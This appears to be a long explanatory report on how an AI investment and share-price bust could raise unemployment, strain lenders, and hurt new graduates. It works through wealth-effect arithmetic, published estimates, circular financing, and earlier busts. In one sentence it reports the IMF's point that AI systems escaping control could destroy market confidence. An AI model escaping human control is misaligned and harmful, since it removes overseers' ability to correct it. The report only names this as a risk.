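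In *What If?*, a set of simulations of recent history, Furman warns that the FRB/US model "tends to show small responses to changes". This is partly because it captures real offsetting forces, such as lower interest rates reviving housebuilding. But its equations were estimated from fairly calm periods, and it deals poorly with supply chains, differences between consumers and the financial system. When Furman used it to simulate a second stimulus package in 2009, the effect was near the low end of the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for the actual one. His figure of half a million is better read as the effect of a mild, orderly bust than as a central forecast.

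### A worked example

The wealth channel is simple enough to calculate by hand for two possible losses. On 6 November 2026, Chinn used $3 trillion as roughly what shareholders would lose if prices did not recover by the end of the year. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the IMF, thinks American households could lose $20 trillion in a crash as bad as the dot-com one. She gave that figure in an essay for *The Economist* that Ara (2025) republished.

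1. **Spending.** Multiply the loss by 2.7 cents per dollar. A $3 trillion loss cuts annual spending by $81 billion.
2. **Share of GDP.** Divide by GDP. If $840 billion is 2.5 percent of GDP, then GDP is about $33.6 trillion, and $81 billion is 0.24 percent of it.
3. **Unemployment.** Halve the result. In the United States, when output is 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, unemployment tends to be about half a point higher. Economists call this Okun's law, after the economist Arthur Okun. Furman's simulation has the same ratio, since 0.6 percent of GDP goes with 0.3 points of unemployment.
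4. **People.** The US labour force is about 170 million, so each tenth of a point is about 170,000 people.

| | $3 trillion loss | $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in annual spending | $81 billion | $540 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| Rise in unemployment | about 0.1 points | about 0.8 points |
| More people out of work | about 200,000 | about 1.4 million |
| Unemployment rate, starting from 4% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

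The first loss would be too small to tell apart from sampling error in the monthly figures. The second would be painful, but unemployment would still be lower than in 2014.

Gopinath's own estimate is worse. She calculated that the $20 trillion loss could cut growth in household spending by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Since 3.5 percent of household spending was then about $700 billion, her figures imply that households spend 3.5 cents less for each dollar lost. In May 2026 she raised her estimate of the hit to GDP to about 2.5 points and spoke of a recession "just purely coming from a wealth shock", according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). A GDP loss of that size would raise unemployment by about 1.25 points, or around 2 million people.

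### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only the first cut in spending. When a restaurant loses customers, its owner and waiters earn less and spend less at other businesses. If each dollar of lost spending eventually cost the economy $1.50, the larger loss would raise unemployment by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.8. The rise would be smaller if we also counted two other effects, because some of what households stop buying is imported and lower interest rates would encourage other spending.

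The calculation also leaves out investment. Losing all the above-trend spending on data centres would take another 0.3 percent off GDP and add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Credit losses and any response from Congress or the Fed are left out too, and these matter more in a severe slump than in a mild one.

Uncertainty would probably make things worse. Chinn expects a disorderly fall in the markets to make people and companies put off spending, whether or not they own shares. He concludes that growth in spending would slow without turning GDP growth negative, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

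Hiring might also fall because recruiting and training someone, like buying a share, costs money now and pays off later. *Connecting Stock Market to Labor Market During the AI Boom* (Lansing and Nucera, 2026), written for the San Francisco Fed, finds that four economic variables account for most of the changes since 1961 in share prices relative to the past ten years' profits. The most important is the noncyclical rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain if the economy were neither booming nor in a slump. This may be because employers value a new worker much as investors value a share.

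If so, pessimism about future profits would lower share prices and hiring together, even if shoppers spent as much as before. But the finding doesn't prove that a crash would cut hiring. If investors decide that chip companies are overpriced, that gives a hospital no reason to think a new nurse is worth less.

Okun's law is also only an average. In the 2008–09 recession, unemployment rose by more than the rule predicts because employers dismissed unusually many people relative to the fall in output. If employers did the same again, the numbers in the table would be too low.

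### Other estimates

The table compares the main published estimates. Except for S&P Global's, which is a count of jobs, the unemployment figures come from halving the loss of output.

| Estimate | Assumed shock | Effect | Rise in US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, 2026 | AI investment pulls back | 0.3 points off US growth | 0.15 points |
| Furman, 2026 | Investment boom ends and AI share gains vanish | 0.5 points off growth in the first year, 0.25 in the second | 0.3–0.4 points |
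| Bivens | Shares fall by a quarter, costing households $10 trillion | 0.65% of US GDP | 0.3 points |
| Chinn, 2025 | Shares fall 26%, costing households $13.3 trillion | 1.3% of US GDP, over several years | 0.65 points |
| *The Economist*, 2025 | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com crash | 1.6% of US GDP | 0.8 points |
| Gopinath, 2025–26 | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com crash, costing households $20 trillion | 2–2.5 points off US growth | 1–1.25 points |
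| S&P Global, 2025 | Shares fall by more than half, and indebted technology companies default | 2.5 million US jobs | up to 1.5 points |
| IMF, 2026 | Investment and shares fall, and the dollar weakens | Up to 1.3 points off world growth in 2028 | No US figure to convert |

Neil Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, gives the mildest estimate, a loss of 0.3 percentage points of growth. It probably covers only the investment channel, since it matches the 0.3 percent of GDP that Furman attributes to investment alone. Brown treats falling share prices as a separate risk to household spending. Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and shrink in 2028, so this scenario is close to its own forecast.

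In *What If?*, an earlier Econbrowser post responding to Gopinath, Chinn applied the 26 percent fall in share values between the end of 2000 and the end of 2001 to the $51 trillion of shares and mutual funds that US households owned in mid-2025. If households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would be 1.9 percent lower, and at 5 cents it would be about 3 percent lower. Chinn thought Gopinath's $20 trillion loss was larger because it probably included foreign-owned shares, but she estimates a separate loss of more than $15 trillion for foreigners. She more likely assumed a steeper fall, since $20 trillion is about 39 percent of $51 trillion, and the S&P 500 lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002.

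The Economist calculated in *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark...* that a crash like the dot-com one would cut households' net worth by 8 percent, when shares made up 21 percent of their wealth. Those figures also imply a fall in share prices of close to two-fifths. The magazine thought the result would be a shallow recession.

S&P Global's *AI Bubble Bursting Would Wipe Out 2.5 Million Jobs* (2025) covers the most severe crash. The text puts the losses "in the tech sector and beyond", which is far more plausible than the headline's claim that they would all be in the US technology sector. A rough calculation supports the 2.5 million total. Halving the value of households' $51 trillion in shares would cut spending by about $690 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, and eliminate about 1.7 million jobs. S&P Global's analysts also assumed large layoffs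 at technology companies and a sharp cut in bank lending, which could account for the rest.

Their claim that the United States would nevertheless avoid a recession is harder to accept. American employers cut about 2.7 million jobs between early 2001 and the summer of 2003, and the NBER called the start of that period a recession. The economy is larger now, though, so 2.5 million jobs is a smaller share of the total.

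The IMF's autumn forecasts, *World Economic Outlook* (2026), include three scenarios for AI. In the best, AI raises productivity and inflation stays low. In another, AI delivers what its makers promise but chip production can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while. In the worst, AI or the profits from it disappoint, investors lose confidence, US investment and Asian exports fall, and share prices crash. The IMF adds that AI systems escaping control, or criminals using them for a devastating cyberattack, could destroy confidence in the same way. It doesn't say which scenario is most likely.

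*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. If growth in 2028 would otherwise have been similar to 2027's, the worst case would reduce it to about 2 percent. World growth has been below 2 percent only a few times since 1970, including in 2009 and 2020. So the IMF's bust would be a serious global slowdown, but much smaller than the slump after the 2008 crisis.

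### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different falls in share prices. Capital Economics appears to assume no fall, Bivens a fall of a quarter, and S&P Global a fall of more than half. By the hand calculation, each further 10 percent fall in the value of household shares reduces spending by about $140 billion and raises unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points.

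How much people cut spending for each dollar lost matters nearly as much. Gopinath's $20 trillion loss would raise unemployment by 0.3 points at INSEE's 1 cent, and by 1.5 points at the 5 cents in Chinn's upper case. Historical data can't settle which is right, because large crashes are rare and other shocks usually come with them. The 2000 crash came just before the attacks of September 2001, and the 2008 crash came with a banking crisis.

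Economists also disagree about how much the boom is adding now, and so how much could be lost. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts the combined contribution of investment and share prices at more than a percentage point of GDP growth. Furman's 0.6 percent is the total that had built up by the third quarter of 2026, more than two years after the boom began. These estimates can't both be right. Some of the difference comes from imports, because Furman subtracts a 75 percent import share, while the institute calls that share an open question.

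Whether a slowdown becomes a recession also depends on how fast the economy was growing beforehand. The IMF expects US growth of 2.3 percent in 2027. Subtracting Furman's half a point leaves 1.8 percent, subtracting *The Economist*'s 1.6 points leaves 0.7 percent, and subtracting Gopinath's 2.5 points leaves a small contraction. The same shock would have looked much worse in late 2025, when forecasters were gloomier. Fortune (2025) reported then that Oxford Economics thought a technology downturn could pull US growth below 1 percent in 2026.

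Unemployment can rise without a recession, though. Companies usually need slightly fewer workers each year to produce the same amount, so an economy growing at 0.7 percent normally creates too few jobs for everyone who wants one. Whether the economy grows by 0.7 percent or shrinks slightly therefore matters much less to workers than headlines suggest.

### Who would lose work first

The first American job losses would probably be at AI start-ups and at the indebted cloud companies that Gensler thinks could go bankrupt, but these companies employ few people. Capital Economics notes that technology hiring has stayed low during the boom, so fewer technology jobs depend on it than the spending might suggest. The economists surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) also expect data centres to create few jobs.

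Construction workers would lose their jobs next, as projects finished and no new ones replaced them. Only about a tenth of the construction spending goes on imports, so nearly all of those losses would fall on Americans. Electricians and pipefitters leaving data centres would also find less work elsewhere, because spending on factories, offices and warehouses is already falling. Power construction rose 6 percent, but it might not help either, since some of the new capacity is for data centres.

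Most of the job losses would come later and in other industries. In the $20 trillion example, lower household spending accounts for about five-sixths of the lost output, and lower investment for the rest. Most shares belong to well-off people, who can most easily cut back on restaurant meals, holidays, new cars and home renovations. So a typical person put out of work by an AI bust might be a waiter, a hotel cleaner or a kitchen fitter. Because households adjust their spending slowly, these losses could continue for a year or more after share prices stopped falling.

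### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea would lose much more from a fall in AI investment than the United States would, because they make most of the advanced chips. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so exporters have few other customers of that size. If half of the $330 billion in lost American orders would have gone to Taiwan and South Korea, the loss would equal about 5 or 6 percent of their combined GDP, compared with the 0.3 percent of GDP that American producers would lose.

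Part of that money would go to their own foreign suppliers, so the true loss would be smaller, but still several times the American one. Capital Economics also expects the two economies to suffer more than the United States. South Korean exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, and across Asia the export boom has hidden weak household spending.

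Employment might fall less than output, because a chip factory costs billions of dollars but employs only a few thousand people, and companies are reluctant to lose engineers they will need when demand returns. Workers on temporary contracts, people building new factories and staff at smaller suppliers would probably suffer first. Bonuses would shrink too, so spending in local shops would fall even where nobody had lost a job.

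Losses on American shares would add to the damage. In past crises the dollar rose, which reduced foreigners' losses by making their remaining American assets worth more in their own currencies. Gopinath doubts that this would happen again, and in the IMF's worst case the dollar falls. The AI boom has helped exporters such as South Korea absorb the high oil and gas prices caused by the Iran war. If the bust came before energy prices fell, these countries would have to pay the same fuel bills with much less export income.

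## What could turn an AI recession into a depression?

In the most pessimistic published estimate of an AI bust, US unemployment rises to about 5.5 percent. During the 1930s it stayed above 14 percent for nine years. By Okun's rule of thumb, output would have to be about 20 percent lower than it would otherwise have been for unemployment to rise by 10 points. That is eight times the loss in Gopinath's worst estimate, so falling share prices and cancelled data centres could not cause a depression on their own. They would have to set off a chain of defaults and credit cuts that the government failed to stop.

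### How a slump feeds on itself

An ordinary recession fades on its own, but debt can keep a slump going. Suppose a developer borrows $100 million for a data centre and its only tenant goes bankrupt. The developer defaults, and the lender sells the building for $60 million, losing $40 million. To repair its finances, the lender refuses loans to other customers, such as a hotel chain or a furniture maker. Those businesses cancel projects and dismiss staff. Some of the dismissed workers stop repaying their own loans, and lenders lose more money.

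How far a lender cuts back depends on its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Suppose a bank must keep $10 of capital for every $100 it lends, and has $100 of loans and $10 of capital. If $2 of the loans go bad, its remaining $8 of capital supports only $80 of loans. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to withdraw $18 of credit, nine times the loss. A household that loses $2 on shares cuts its annual spending by about 5 cents, so the same loss does far more harm to the economy when it falls on a lender with little capital to spare. With $13 of capital, the bank could have taken the loss and carried on lending.

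Falling prices make debts harder to repay. The economist Irving Fisher described the process in 1933, when American farmers were living through it: "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." A farmer who owed $1,000 in 1929, when wheat sold for about $1 a bushel, had to sell 1,000 bushels to repay it. By 1932 wheat sold for about 38 cents, and the same debt took about 2,600 bushels. Farmers sold whatever they could to keep up their payments, which pushed prices down further.

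Investors who borrow to buy shares can set off a similar spiral. If a fund with $10 of its own money borrows $40, it can hold $50 of shares. If prices then fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth $45 and the fund has $5 of its own left. To get back to $4 of debt for every $1 of its own, it has to sell $20 of shares, nearly half of what it holds. Its sales lower prices for every other fund in the same position.

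The IMF's stability report of October 2026 treats this kind of amplification as the main danger. According to Xinhua's summary of the report, *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), an AI correction need not threaten the financial system by itself, but it could if weaknesses in the system magnified it and lenders cut credit.

### Who has lent to the AI boom

By October 2026 companies owed more than $1.1 trillion in bonds and other publicly traded debt tied to AI computing, according to the Fed figures in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*. That excludes private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, for which nobody has a reliable total. In August, Gomes (2026) complained in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the central bank could not see who was funding the spending. The Fed's November report was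 the first to include a section on the question.

The $1.1 trillion of AI debt is a little over 3 percent of GDP. Subprime mortgages, which were home loans to people with poor credit records, totaled about $1.3 trillion in early 2007, or about 9 percent of GDP at the time. Technology companies with strong credit ratings issued most of the AI debt, as 樊 reports, and can repay it from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

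But the cushion is getting thinner. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that big cloud companies now issue 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. The IMF found that their free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, was falling fast. In a November conversation that Krugman published as *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Bernstein said that borrowing had not been much of a concern when he and Cummings first wrote about a bubble, but that he now counts it as an extra danger.

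The weakest borrowers are data-centre developers and the smaller cloud companies, which have more debt and less profit. They could suffer Fisher's spiral even while overall prices were rising. A cloud company that buys chips on credit owes a fixed sum, but the rent it can charge for an hour of computing depends on the market. If rents halve, it has to sell twice as many hours to make its payments, and rents fall further when its competitors try to do the same.

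Its lenders would also struggle to recover their money. AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, whereas the fibre-optic cable left over from the telecom boom lasted for decades. Chip designers, such as Nvidia, that have guaranteed the chips' resale value would have to cover part of the lenders' losses.

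### Circular financing

In 14 deals since 2023 that the IMF reviewed, investors led by the big cloud companies put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into financially weaker AI firms. In return, they secured $1.4 trillion in promised orders for chips and computing services. The equity and debt total about $950 billion, close to Georgieva's figure.

The danger is that a company's losses could all arrive at once. A supplier might buy $3 billion of a developer's shares, lend it $6 billion and expect $14 billion of orders from it. If the developer failed, the shares would become worthless, the loan would go bad and the orders would disappear, all in the same month. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", and its assistant director Jason Wu called it a "triple whammy". Unlike most lenders, the supplier couldn't expect some of its business to do well while its borrower was in trouble.

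The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also raises Georgieva's concern that such deals hide the real demand for AI. Barr is less worried about the suppliers. He says their stakes are a fairly small share of their balance sheets, though the money is essential to the firms that receive it. This suggests that a bust would bankrupt developers and start-ups, while Microsoft or Amazon would lose money but survive. The IMF adds that a handful of the funded firms account for most of the financing and promised orders, so the bankruptcy of one of them could do a large share of the damage.

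### Banks, insurers and pension funds

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit funds and utilities. Losing a tenth of that, which would be a very high loss rate for lending that includes loans to Microsoft, would cost them $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks lost more than $550 billion in a hypothetical severe recession and still had more capital than the rules require. In EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr is similarly not very worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital.

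An AI bust would also hit other loans, though. The stress test's hypothetical recession already includes losses on credit cards, offices and company loans, and AI losses would add to them. Banks elsewhere are less secure. In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets fall below their capital requirements, up from 18 percent a year earlier (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Barr himself warned in June that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). If regulators keep loosening the rules, the best argument against a repeat of 2008 will get weaker.

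Much of the risk is outside banks. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to mid-sized firms) hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. Some business development companies are already limiting withdrawals, and more money is leaving them than coming in. The limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but a fund that is losing money to withdrawals has little to lend. It is unclear how much the withdrawals have to do with AI lending.

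Private-credit funds have also promised to lend to many companies on demand, much as a credit card issuer does. In a panic, the companies would all borrow at once to build up cash. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that the funds might then have nothing left for the firms that needed credit most.

Pension funds that lose money on data-centre bonds can usually avoid selling quickly, because nobody can withdraw a pension overnight. But a fund that also uses derivatives can be required to hand over cash within days when markets move. In September 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds to raise such cash, which pushed down bond prices and led to more demands for cash. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19 billion of bonds. According to the IMF, pension funds and insurers now hold more derivatives and more assets that are hard to sell, and rely more on the same few asset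 managers, which makes it more likely that many would sell at once.

Hedge funds are the most likely to be forced to sell. Their borrowing is the highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, and a few funds account for most of it.

The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, said in an October report that financiers are repackaging speculative data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments "in a manner eerily reminiscent of the subprime bubble", according to *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026). The similarity to 2008 is real, since a buyer several steps removed from a data centre can easily misjudge its tenant. But repackaging did so much damage in 2008 because banks and investment firms kept huge amounts of the repackaged debt, funding it with little capital and with money borrowed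 overnight. An endowment that loses a tenth of its bond portfolio will spend less, but it won't have to call in loans.

Household finances are also stronger than in 2007. Household debt is low relative to GDP by historical standards, and most homeowners owe far less than their home is worth, though late payments on car loans are well above normal. In 2008, people who lost their jobs often also owed more than their homes were worth. Today the largest AI debts belong to companies, and a fall in share prices would cause fewer families to default.

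### What the Fed could do

The Fed normally cuts its interest rate when a recession begins, but that would be harder this time because inflation is above its 2 percent target. The IMF also expects oil to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up nearly 41 percent in a year. In mid-November, Wall Street forecasters expected two rate rises by early 2027, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

A bust would ease the conflict, because prices rise more slowly when people spend less. But the Fed might react late. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the Fed left interest rates unchanged, partly because high oil prices had its policymakers worried about inflation. It cut rates three weeks later. If the Iran war keeps fuel prices high, the Fed could hesitate for the same reason.

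The Fed also has less room to cut interest rates than it had in earlier busts. It lowered its rate by more than 5 percentage points after the dot-com crash and again starting in 2007. At the end of 2025 the rate was 3.5 to 3.75 percent, so unless the Fed raises it substantially first, cuts would bring it to zero sooner. The Fed could then buy bonds to lower long-term interest rates, as it did after 2008 and in 2020. It could also use emergency powers to lend beyond banks, as it did in both crises to support money-market funds and other parts of the financial system that deposit insurance does not protect. Those powers would matter a lot in an AI bust because so much of the risky debt lies outside banks, but the Fed needs the Treasury's approval to use them.

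Gopinath doubts that the United States could respond as well as it has in the past. Her reasons include political pressure on the Fed's independence, a weaker dollar and record government debt. If investors stopped trusting the Fed to control inflation, long-term interest rates could stay high even while the Fed cut short-term ones, and mortgages and company loans would not get much cheaper.

### Safety nets and the federal budget

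Some help, such as unemployment insurance, arrives without a vote in Congress. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, replacing a little under half of a typical worker's former pay. This helps laid-off workers keep buying groceries and paying rent, so fewer businesses lose customers. But only about three in ten unemployed Americans receive benefits. After 2008 Congress extended them to as long as 99 weeks, and it would need to extend them again in a long slump.

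Deposit insurance does even more to prevent a depression. The government guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor in each bank, so most people have no reason to withdraw their money when they hear a bad rumour. Many companies keep far more than that in their accounts, which is why technology start-ups rushed to pull their money out of Silicon Valley Bank over two days in March 2023. The government then covered all of the bank's deposits, including those over the limit.

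Deep slumps have also needed large relief packages, and the federal government is in a worse position to fund one than it was in 2007. Since then, federal debt held by the public has risen from about 35 percent of GDP to about 100 percent, and the annual deficit has risen from about 1 percent to about 6 percent. Vamvakidis and Wu conclude that governments have "much less room" to support their economies after a shock than they used to. In April the IMF had already ranked high government debt among the more urgent weaknesses in world finance and private credit among the less urgent.

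Still, high debt makes relief more expensive but not impossible. In 2020, when federal debt was already about 80 percent of GDP, Congress passed more than $2 trillion of support in a single law. The government's borrowing costs fell because frightened investors wanted safe American bonds. Investors are less certain to want those bonds in an AI bust, since the dollar falls in the IMF's worst case.

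Politics may limit a government rescue more than money does. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for the industry. Open Markets also wants a commitment against AI bailouts, and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, warns that another rescue would enrich the wealthy and deepen political divisions. The government could let an AI developer go bankrupt and still prevent a depression, as long as it protected depositors and kept sound lenders lending. But in a panic, it would be hard to convince voters that this is different from bailing out AI companies. In 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

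### Four earlier busts

| Bust | What collapsed | Who owed the debt | Policy response | Peak US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | Railway building | Railway companies, to American and European bondholders | No central bank; the president vetoed an increase in the money supply | No official count; a later estimate is about 8% |
| 1929–33 | Share prices, then banks | Share buyers, farmers, homeowners and companies | The Fed let thousands of banks fail and raised rates in 1931; Congress raised taxes in 1932 | 24.9% |
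| 2001 | Technology shares and telecom spending | Telecom companies, mostly to bondholders | The Fed cut rates from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year; Congress cut taxes | 6.3% |
| 2008 | House prices | Households, to banks and investors | Rates near zero, a bank rescue of up to $700 billion and a stimulus of about $800 billion | 10.0% |

Before 1873, American railway companies borrowed to lay track through areas that had few people or goods to carry. In September 1873, Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had been selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, ran out of money and closed. Within a few years, about a quarter of the country's railway companies were bankrupt. Like the railways, AI companies are building ahead of their revenue and rely on bondholders and foreign investors.

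The NBER dates the slump at 65 months, the longest on its list, though the economist Joseph Davis has argued from production data that output began to recover in 1875. Prices fell throughout the 1870s, partly because the government was preparing to return to the gold standard, so other debtors, like the wheat farmer, had to repay fixed debts as prices fell. Nobody is proposing to shrink the US money supply today.

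**The Great Depression, 1929–33.** Before the 1929 crash, many investors bought shares with borrowed money, and the Fed raised interest rates to discourage them. Both have parallels in 2026, but loans to buy shares are now smaller relative to GDP. Brokers' loans reached about 8 percent of GDP in 1929. At the end of 2025, American investors had borrowed about $1.2 trillion against their shares, or about 4 percent of GDP.

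The 1929 stock market crash did not cause the Depression by itself. By April 1930 the Dow Jones index had recovered about half of its losses. Then about 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, uninsured depositors lost their savings, and the money supply and prices collapsed. In October 1931, with unemployment already very high, the Fed raised rates from 1.5 to 3.5 percent to stop gold from leaving the country. Federal spending was only about 3 percent of GDP in 1929, so it could do little to replace lost private spending. It is now about 23 percent, and most of it, such as pensions and health care, continues during a recession.

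**The dot-com and telecom bust, 2001.** Telecom companies had laid far more cable than customers needed, and equipment makers had lent them money to buy their products. One supplier, Lucent, had promised telecom companies about $8 billion in such financing, and when its borrowers went bankrupt it lost both the loans and the sales. This is the closest precedent for circular financing. Yet the damage did not spread to the banking system, and only 15 American banks failed in 2001 and 2002. NPR attributes the mild recession partly to the small role of debt in the boom.

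The AI boom may not stay that small. Barr says the big cloud companies' spending and borrowing have not yet passed the totals of the telecom boom, but the Fed expects that investment could soon grow faster than it did then. The companies doing most of the spending are much richer than the telecom firms were, so they could absorb larger losses and also keep building for longer before anyone forced them to stop.

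**The housing crisis, 2008.** Lenders earned fees for arranging mortgages and then sold the loans on, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could pay. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* recounts how lax disclosure and misleading accounts kept regulators from seeing how large the risks were. The AI boom is opaque in some of the same ways. Barr says that complicated financing can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A lender who can't tell which firms are in trouble may refuse to lend to any of them.

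Scherer, in *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, goes further, arguing that an AI bust could do more harm than 2008 did. That would require AI debt to grow several times over, or much more of it to end up with lenders who have little capital and can lose their funding overnight. Neither has happened, but borrowing is growing so quickly that this could change within two years. For now, 2001 is a better guide than 2008 to how an AI bust might spread, though with more debt, slower help from the Fed and a more expensive rescue if one were needed.

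## What would a recession do to new workers, and would it speed up automation?

A recession would hurt people looking for a first job more than people already in work, even if no employer used AI. It might also make employers automate faster, but that is less certain. The evidence for this comes mostly from three American recessions, and economists who looked for the same pattern in other rich countries did not find it.

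### Why beginners suffer first

When sales fall, the cheapest way for an employer to save money is to stop hiring, because leaving a post empty costs nothing up front. Layoffs involve severance pay, upset the remaining staff and waste training that the employer will want again when sales recover.

Fewer jobs also become vacant in a recession, because people hold on to the ones they have. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) cites an estimate that about two-thirds of hiring replaces workers who have left. US resignations fell by about two-fifths between 2007 and 2009. Hiring fell by a third in 2008 and did not begin to recover until 2010.

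New graduates depend on new hiring, and in a recession they have to compete for fewer openings with experienced people who have just lost their jobs. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020), a review of the research, reports that higher-paying firms cut hiring more than other firms in the same industry. This does lasting damage because young workers get much of their pay growth by changing jobs. A typical American has seven employers in the first ten years of work and roughly doubles their earnings in that time.

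### How much a bad start costs

Economists measure how much a recession harms new workers by comparing people who started work in good and bad times. National comparisons are unreliable because the class of 2009 differs from the class of 2006 in more than the job market it entered, so most researchers compare regions. If unemployment jumps in one province but not in another, and graduates in the first then earn less than usual, the local job market is probably the cause. Researchers use these differences to estimate how much each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowers earnings in each later year.

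Some students stay at university when the job market is bad, which could distort the comparison. To avoid this, researchers use the year in which a student would normally have graduated.

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, a period that included the deep recession of the early 1980s. For each extra percentage point of unemployment when they graduated, they earned 6 to 8 percent less in their first year. Fifteen years later they were still 2.5 percent behind, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*. Kahn thinks they had to start in lower-level jobs or in the wrong field while luckier graduates learned the work they had trained for, so they were behind when they eventually returned to their own field.

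Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, had much better data, covering more than 20 years of male Canadian graduates and their employers. They found that a 5-percentage-point rise in unemployment, typical of a Canadian recession, cut first-year earnings by about 9 percent. The gap halved within five years and closed by the tenth. Over the decade, graduates lost about 5 percent of their earnings, or about $35,000 for someone who would otherwise have earned $700,000.

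The two results are far apart. Kahn's figure would mean a first-year loss of 30 percent or more in a recession the size of the Canadian one. Her survey was small, and Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that such surveys cannot fully separate the effect of a bad start from other differences between years and states. *Cashier or Consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2014) also points to a smaller loss. Among Americans who graduated from 1974 to 2011, a large recession cut first-year earnings by about 10 percent. Hourly pay fell by about 4 percent, and the rest of the loss came from graduates finding less work.

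The table shows each result as a loss per percentage-point rise in unemployment. Von Wachter reports that the loss is roughly proportional to the rise, so the fourth column multiplies each figure by 1.5, the number of points S&P Global estimates unemployment would rise in an AI bust. That is the worst published estimate.

| Study | Who | First-year loss per extra point | Loss after a 1.5-point rise | How long it lasts |
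|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | White male US graduates, 1979–89 | 6–8% | 9–12% | Still 2.5% after 15 years |
| Altonji and colleagues | US graduates, 1974–2011 | 2–2.5% | 3–4% | About 10 years |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Male Canadian graduates | 1.8% | 2.7% | 10 years |
| Schwandt and von Wachter, in von Wachter's review | All new US workers, late 1970s on | 3.8% | 5.7% | 10–15 years |

With Furman's milder bust, which adds 0.3 points to unemployment, the last three rows give first-year losses of roughly 0.5 to 1 percent, which few graduates would notice. These figures may understate the damage if employers are already hiring very little when the bust begins, because the unemployment rate would then be a poorer measure of how hard it is to get a first job.

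Older workers lose less. The 3.8 percent loss for new workers compares with about 2 percent for the workforce as a whole.

### Who recovers and who doesn't

Most people who graduate in a recession recover by changing employers. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that these graduates started at smaller, lower-paying firms, which accounted for up to 40 to 50 percent of their lasting loss in earnings. For about five years, they then changed jobs more often than other graduates, usually moving to better firms.

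The graduates whose college and degree subject predicted the highest pay caught up within two to four years. Those with the lowest predicted pay often never did, and they lost 8 percent of their first ten years' earnings, more than four times the share lost by those at the top. To explain why, Oreopoulos and colleagues built a model in which changing jobs gets harder with age, as people marry and buy homes. In the model, someone who gets few job offers may still be at a poor employer when changing jobs stops being practical.

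People without degrees lose more than college graduates. In the US data, the loss for high-school graduates was about twice as large and lasted longer. Non-white workers also lost more, mainly because they worked fewer weeks in the first four years.

Some effects last into middle age. *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2023) reports higher rates of disability, fewer marriages and more deaths from lung, liver and heart disease among people who started work in a downturn. The size of these effects is less certain than the size of the early loss of pay, because many other things have happened to these people by then.

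The effect of a recession on new workers also depends on national hiring customs. In Japan most graduates get permanent jobs through recruitment fairs at the end of university, and those who miss out can't go back the next year. Von Wachter describes the result as a prolonged period of unstable and part-time work.

### Why firms might automate in a slump

None of this requires new technology. The second question is whether employers use a slump to replace jobs for good.

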